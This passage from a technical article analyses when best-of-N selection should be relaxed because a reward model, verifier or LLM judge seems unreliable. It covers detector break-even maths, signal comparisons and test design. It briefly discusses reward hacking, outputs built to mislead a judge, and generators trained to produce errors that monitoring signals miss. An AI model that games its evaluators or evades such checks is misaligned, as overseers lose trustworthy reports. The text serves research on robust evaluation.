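The researchers tested soft best-of-N at N = 75, with β scaled to the usual spread of the scores. When the arm responded too weakly, β = 16 raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. When it responded too strongly, β = 8 raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2%. With position noise, the best improvement was about one percentage point. They compared only four finite values of β, all on the same tasks, so the best results probably overstate the improvement slightly.

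Both larger figures are slightly above the 49.8% that the perfect verifier achieved with hard selection. The differences could be chance, but they could also arise because the verifier is perfect only over the next five steps. An action can look best over five steps and still leave the robot badly placed for the rest of the task, so even an accurate short-term score is a proxy for performance on the whole task.

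They also refitted the weights on safety and progress, following SLOP, and compared the results with soft selection using β = 16 and the original weights. In the tasks near people where safe completion had fallen, the new weights brought it to 86% at N = 75, with violations at 4%. Results across all the test cases were mixed.

| Verifier error | Safe completion, original weights | New weights | Violations, original weights | New weights |
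|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position noise | 45.5% | 47.7% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 54.2% | 48.8% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 52.3% | 53.9% | 5.4% | 4.4% |

The new weights also changed how strongly the system favored high-scoring options, so these differences cannot be attributed solely to the balance between safety and progress. For position noise, the fitting procedure set the weight on safety to zero, apparently because the verifier's safety predictions were too noisy to improve the average score. Without those predictions, the robot finished more tasks safely but broke safety rules slightly more often.

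## Setting the rule and testing it against a fixed setting

In the robot experiments, Khattar and colleagues found that no single β gave both the most safe completions and the fewest violations under every verifier error. A controller that recognized each error and changed β might therefore beat any fixed setting, but perhaps not by much. With position noise, β = 2 gave 45.8% safe completion, only 1.3 percentage points more than always taking the top-scoring action. Whether a rule for individual prompts can do better depends largely on the share of prompts where selection does harm.

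### The cost of false alarms

Suppose that selection raises accuracy from 60% to 80% on 90% of prompts (the good prompts) and cuts it from 60% to 30% on the other 10% (the bad ones). Always selecting gives 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75.0%. Now add a detector that flags some prompts, and return an unselected answer to those. Each flagged bad prompt gains 30 points and each flagged good prompt loses 20. If the detector catches a share c of the bad prompts and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, the overall gain in percentage points is

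0.1 × 30 × c − 0.9 × 20 × f = 3c − 18f.

The gain is positive only if the false-alarm rate f is below one sixth of the catch rate c. A detector that catches 70% of bad prompts and wrongly flags 10% of good ones gains 2.1 − 1.8 = 0.3 points, for an accuracy of 75.3%. A perfect detector reaches 78% accuracy.

In general, if a share b of prompts are bad, selection costs L points on a bad prompt and gains G points on a good one, the condition is

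f/c < bL / ((1 − b)G).

If only 2% of prompts are bad, the false-alarm rate must stay below about 3% of the catch rate, and even a perfect detector would add just 0.6 points.

For a single prompt, the same condition means that the system should stop selecting when the chance that the prompt is bad exceeds G/(G + L), which is 40% here. Of the prompts that the 70% detector flags, 44% are bad, so the detector helps slightly even though most of its flags are false alarms.

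Whether a warning is worth acting on can depend on how common errors are. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested LLM judges on planted clinical errors. If 5% of cases contained an error, 63% of the strongest judge's warnings would be right, but if 1% did, only 25% would be. With the gains and losses in the example, acting on those warnings would help at the 5% error rate and do harm at the 1% rate.

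Studies of reliability signals usually report AUC, which here measures how well a signal ranks bad prompts as riskier than good ones. The table converts AUC into accuracy for the example, using the threshold with the largest gain. The conversion assumes that the signal is normally distributed with the same spread for good and bad prompts.

| AUC | Bad prompts caught | Good prompts flagged | Gain over always selecting |
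|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2% | 0.3% | 0.01 points |
| 0.80 | 18% | 1.8% | 0.22 points |
| 0.90 | 47% | 2.9% | 0.88 points |
| 0.95 | 65% | 2.7% | 1.48 points |
| 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 3.00 points |

Under the same assumption, the detector that catches 70% of bad prompts with a 10% false alarm rate has an AUC of 0.90. Its threshold is too loose, and a stricter one nearly triples the gain even though it misses more bad prompts.

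### From signal to setting

A developer can derive the rule from the offline audit in four steps:

1. Record the signal for each labelled prompt.
2. Sort the prompts into a few groups, from the most reliable signal to the least.
3. Compute the true-reward curve V(N) for each group and pick its best N, without letting N rise as the signal gets worse.
4. Test the rule on other prompts.

If the best N drops suddenly, say from 64 to 1, a single threshold is enough. If it falls gradually, a smooth mapping from the signal to N or β can do better. The theory by Huang and colleagues suggests one such mapping, in which the best N for a prompt is roughly proportional to the evaluator's error raised to the power −2/3. Doubling the error would reduce N from 64 to about 40.

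That formula needs a signal proportional to the error, whereas a threshold needs only a signal that ranks prompts correctly. Disagreement, distance and score shape are all measured on arbitrary scales, so a threshold is the safer starting point. Switching abruptly between the two settings does little harm, because they perform about equally well on prompts near a well-chosen threshold.

A signal can also be trained to estimate a probability directly. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trains a linear model on a judge's hidden states, labeled by whether each past verdict was right. A developer could train the same kind of model to estimate the probability that selection will do harm, then compare that estimate with the 40% break-even point.

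Some rules treat intermediate scores separately. The rule in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) rejects a response that scores below a lower threshold, accepts one that scores above an upper threshold, and sends anything in between to an oracle, a trusted source of correct verdicts.

The best threshold also depends on how many candidates remain. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, an LLM checks patches written by software agents. With a single attempt, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because when the checker rejected a correct patch, there was no other patch to use instead. The paper's planner used no checker for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

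#### Sampling in two stages

A system that computes the signal only after drawing every candidate has already used most of the compute. It can instead draw four candidates, compute the signal, and draw another 28 only if the signal looks good. With the 70% detector, which flags 16% of prompts, this would reduce the average number of candidates from 32 to 27.5. The fallback answer requires no extra candidates, because a random choice among the first four is an unselected answer.

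A small first batch will miss rare problems. If the evaluator badly overrates 2% of candidates, a batch of four has an 8% chance of containing at least one of them, and a batch of 32 has a 48% chance. The first check therefore works best for problems that affect the whole prompt, such as an unfamiliar topic. The system should check the final winner separately. The developer should set the first threshold using batches of four, because signals such as agreement between evaluators change with batch size.

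*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) draws small batches until a candidate's score passes a calibrated threshold for an acceptable answer, and can abstain or use a fallback if none does. This saves compute on easy prompts, but the reward model sets both the standard and the scores, so an overrated answer can end the search early. Such answers have the most chances to appear on hard prompts, which use the most batches. Sriraman and Block leave open whether their guarantees extend to adaptive sampling.

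#### Fixing the fallback

The developer should choose the fallback before testing the detector, because the break-even point depends on it. In the example, the fallback is right 60% of the time. If a better one were right 70% of the time on both kinds of prompt, a catch would gain 40 points and a false alarm would lose 10. The break-even false-alarm rate would then be four ninths of the catch rate, and the detector with a 70% catch rate would gain 1.9 points instead of 0.3.

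Majority voting, which doesn't use the evaluator, is one candidate fallback for tasks with short answers. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compared it with a learned verifier on GSM8K. On prompts where most samples were correct, voting picked a right answer 99.7% of the time and the verifier 92.7%. Where correct samples were in the minority, voting succeeded only 19.3% of the time, slightly less often than a random choice. Voting is therefore a good fallback if the flagged prompts are mostly ones the base model can solve, which the developer can check on labelled data.

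### A test that isolates detection

#### A tuned fixed setting as the baseline

The right baseline is the best fixed setting rather than the current one. Suppose the system in the example always selects from 64 candidates, and that a cap of N = 8 would give 79% accuracy on good prompts and 50% on bad ones. The cap alone reaches 76.1% overall, which beats the detector's 75.3%. Adding the same detector to the capped system lowers accuracy to 75.1%, because a catch now gains only 10 points and a false alarm loses 19.

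The developer should therefore tune N or β for the baseline on the same labelled prompts used to set the controller's rule, and give both systems the same average compute.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* contains the closest published comparison of this kind. Its method, SPLIT, uses a small labelled pilot to estimate how hard the tasks are and how often the verifier is wrong, then picks one plan for all tasks within a budget. On tasks outside the pilot, the plan came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight. Every simple rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost 2.5 points or more in at least one setting.

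An adaptive version stops working on a task once the tests accept a program and moves the unused budget to unsolved tasks. On programming problems, it beat the fixed plan by an average of 0.56 points and roughly matched the best fixed plan chosen in hindsight. Most of the gain came from moving the budget. Because this version responds to whether the tests have accepted a program, not to whether they are reliable, it is only indirect evidence about controllers.

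#### Held-out domains and labelled winners

A random split of prompts puts the same kinds of task in both halves, so it cannot show whether a signal works on unfamiliar kinds. A stronger test would be to set the rule on, say, mathematics and chat, and measure it on programming. SPLIT's tests used other tasks from the same benchmarks. Khattar and colleagues refitted the verifier's weights. For two of the verifier errors, they tested the new weights on 57 cases they had not used for fitting, but for position noise they tested them on the fitting cases. Even the 57 cases had the same simulated error as the fitting cases.

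The developer should collect true labels for the answers that each system returns, since evaluators make different errors on selected answers than on typical candidates. The two systems can differ only on flagged prompts, so only those need labels. The test may still need to be large. In the original example, if the two answers to a prompt are right or wrong independently, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the 0.3-point gain needs about 67,000 prompts, including about 11,000 flagged ones to label. With the stricter threshold, about 3,700 prompts are enough, with about 270 to label.

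Using a stronger judge for the labels can distort the result. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that random noise in such labels looks exactly like an error shared by all the evaluators but doesn't change their disagreement. Researchers could then wrongly conclude that disagreement misses real errors. Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to estimate each evaluator's errors with two sets of labels whose own errors are independent, such as labels from an exact answer check and from a judge. Taking the covariance between the two estimates cancels the noise.

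The developer should also report results for each kind of failure, because an average can hide the fact that a detector catches strange outputs but misses everything else. *RH-Detect* (2026) could supply test cases. It puts 92,761 labelled examples of reward hacking and related behavior from eleven datasets into one format, and compares how well language models detect different categories. These examples can test detection, but testing a controller also requires winners from the system it will control.

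#### The shuffling control

Even a gain over the baseline may not come from per-input detection. To check, the developer records the setting the controller chose for each prompt, randomly reassigns those settings among the prompts, and measures accuracy again. Shuffling keeps the same mix of settings but breaks the link between each setting and its prompt, so any gain that remains did not come from detection.

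In a system that selects far too aggressively, selection might raise accuracy from 60% to 65% on 60% of prompts and lower it from 60% to 30% on the rest, so always selecting gives 51.0% overall. A worthless signal that turns selection off for a random half of the prompts raises accuracy to 55.5%, and shuffling the signal leaves it at 55.5%. The best fixed setting is never to select, which gives 60%.

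In the original example, shuffling the 70% detector's flags lowers accuracy from 75.3% to 72.6%, so the flags do contain information about which prompts are bad. Even so, using the detector barely improves on always selecting. The developer needs the shuffle to check whether the signal carries information, and the comparison with always selecting to check whether that information is worth using.

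A stricter test shuffles settings only within each domain. If a gain disappears when settings are shuffled across domains but survives when they are shuffled within them, the signal distinguishes domains but not individual prompts, and a fixed cap for each domain would work as well. One shuffle gives a noisy result, so the developer should average over many. The same control would show whether Best-of-Tails benefits from adapting to each prompt or just from using an intermediate α.

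### How the signals compare

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) provides the most direct comparison for LLM judges, testing how well five signals rank a judge panel's majority verdicts by their risk of being wrong. Four were standard measures of uncertainty, based on the split of votes, the panel's average probability, each judge's own confidence, and a statistical model of annotators' error rates.

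The fifth, SCUR, is their own. It fits a model of how each judge responds to items and to changes in the instructions, without using correct answers, and combines three measurements:

- how close the panel's modelled preference is to an even split
- how uncertain each judge is, and how poorly its probability matches a prediction from the other judges
- how much the predicted verdict changes when the answers swap places or the rubric changes

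SCUR converts each measurement to a percentile z, from 0 for the least risky to 1 for the most, and computes

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3).

One very high percentile is enough to make the total risk high. In one case, all the judges agreed on a wrong answer, but their verdict was extremely sensitive to changed conditions, so the risk was 0.967. Two of the five benchmarks lacked data for the third measurement, so SCUR used only the first two measurements on them.

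| Benchmark | Wrong verdicts | AUC, vote split | AUC, average probability | AUC, SCUR | Wrong in SCUR's safer half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 7.9% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 16.0% |

SCUR had the highest AUC on every benchmark, although its lead over the average probability was under 0.01 on HaluEval and MMLU. It also ranked errors best among verdicts on which at least 80% of the judges agreed, where disagreement gives little help in finding errors. The two smallest benchmarks had 83 and 40 test items, so their figures are uncertain.

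These signals are more useful for deciding what a person should review than for deciding when to ignore the judges. The figures imply that, of the verdicts in SCUR's riskier half, 49% were wrong on Chatbot Arena, 40% on MMLU and 31% on HaluEval. Replacing those verdicts with coin tosses would barely change the error rate on Chatbot Arena and would raise it on the other two.

Other studies report similar or weaker detection. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trained a model to predict when each judge would be reliable, with most AUCs between 0.63 and 0.78. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) tested one judge's own confidence and found AUCs of 0.74 and 0.84 for yes-or-no checks, 0.68 for choosing between two answers, and 0.55 and 0.60 for graded ratings. Best-of-N with a judge often relies on graded ratings, which had the lowest AUCs. In the example, a detector with an AUC below 0.8 would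 gain less than a quarter of a point, although the gain would be larger if bad prompts were more common.

For reward models, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared more than a dozen methods on three preference datasets in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. For each method, they measured the error of its reward predictions on the half of the answers it rated most certain. The ranking of the methods changed between datasets. On UltraFeedback, the mean squared error was 0.47 for an ensemble and 0.95 for dropout, but on PKU-SafeRLHF dropout did better, with 0.07 against the ensemble's 0.11.

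Their own method, which predicts a range of rewards and calibrates its width, did best on all three. But the measure also depends on prediction accuracy, so a method can score well even with poor uncertainty estimates. The experiments used existing answers with known ratings, not answers selected as the best of many candidates. *RewardUQ*, which tests uncertainty more directly, also found that no method was always best.

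Afrin and Shihab compared ways of combining five reward models, using actual best-of-32 winners on 120 test questions from GSM8K. The plain mean gave a correct answer on 10.0% of the questions. The minimum and a disagreement penalty each reached 10.8%, a difference of one question. About 37% of the questions had at least one correct candidate, and every rule missed most of those. The base model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, and results might differ with a stronger one.

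They also prove that the evaluators' scores alone cannot reveal an error that every evaluator shares. If an answer's true reward were higher by some amount h and every evaluator's error were lower by h, the scores would be exactly the same, so no function of them can tell the two cases apart. Detecting a shared error therefore requires outside evidence or an extra assumption.

More judges can still help on some tasks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine added 4.8 percentage points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, at N = 64. On MATH-500, the change was between −0.3 and +0.1 points, and a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight judges.

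The table sets these results against the earlier predictions.

| Failure | Signals predicted to show it | Evidence from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Output far from the training data | Distance, and usually disagreement | Uncertainty estimates predicted errors on standard preference data in the tests by Pan and colleagues, who did not test unfamiliar winners |
| Ordinary output with an overrated feature | Little, if the evaluators share the bias | The proof by Afrin and Shihab supports this for scores alone; Ba and colleagues found some errors behind strong agreement, partly by changing the judging conditions |
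| Output that passes an incomplete check | An unlike check, or many failures before a pass | No direct comparison; the judges in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* often accepted the same wrong answers |
| Output built to mislead a judge | Disagreement with an unlike judge | *RH-Detect* compares language models as monitors, but not disagreement, distance or score shape |

None of these comparisons uses a signal to lower N or β and then measures the result against a tuned fixed setting.

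### Deployed systems and updates

There appears to be no public evidence from a live product that applies less selection pressure when its evaluator seems unreliable, and none of the studies above reports on one. Cursor's judge and OpenHands' critic both choose among several attempts by software agents, so a controller that does this could be added to either. Companies may already use such controllers without publishing the details.

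A deployed rule would need to be tested again after every update. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* measured how often the original HumanEval tests accept wrong programs. The rate was 1.5% for programs by Vicuna 7B, an early open model, and 31% for programs by GPT-4o. A better base model can therefore make the same tests much less reliable.

Reward models behaved differently. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 passed more wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from the 8B version. When the researchers reset the threshold so that 90% of each base model's correct answers passed, the pattern disappeared. Resetting a threshold requires labelled answers from the new base model, and tests that only pass or fail a program have no threshold to reset.

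Changing the evaluator also calls for a new audit. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) proposes checking the new judge's accuracy, its biases, how much its errors overlap with other judges' errors, and whether the software reads its verdicts correctly.

An update that improves the evaluator can also make a helpful controller harmful. If the share of bad prompts in the example falls from 10% to 5%, always selecting reaches 77.5%, and the 70% detector then lowers the result by 0.85 points instead of raising it by 0.3.

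The thresholds can adapt during use if trusted labels keep arriving. The system in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* adjusts them with each verdict from the oracle. But if it consults the oracle only about middling scores, it gets no feedback on wrong answers it confidently accepted. Sending the oracle a small random sample of accepted answers would provide that feedback.

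### Training against the signal

Developers may later train the base model to get high scores and low uncertainty, or train it on answers that the controlled system selected. The new model can then learn to produce errors that the signal misses. In the original example, where the false alarm rate is 10%, the detector does harm once its catch rate falls below 60%.

Evaluators can agree with each other even when they are wrong. In the reinforcement-learning experiments by Coste and colleagues, a penalty on disagreement kept disagreement low. The generator may have learned to avoid doubtful outputs, or it may have moved toward errors that every evaluator shares.

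Existing guarantees don't establish that adjusting optimization pressure at runtime will work. Afrin and Shihab's bounds hold when a search reacts to earlier scores, but only if the evaluators' errors stay within known limits throughout. They note that training a generator alongside its evaluators can violate this condition. Pan and colleagues, whose method uses uncertainty during training, warn that large changes in the generator's outputs may make their calibration unreliable. Sahoo and colleagues used the same three reward models for both the reward and the uncertainty signal, so training puts direct pressure on that signal.

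A developer can keep one check, such as human review of randomly chosen winners, out of training and use it to measure the catch rate after each training run. If the developer then trains on the results, the check becomes another target, and the developer needs a new check.
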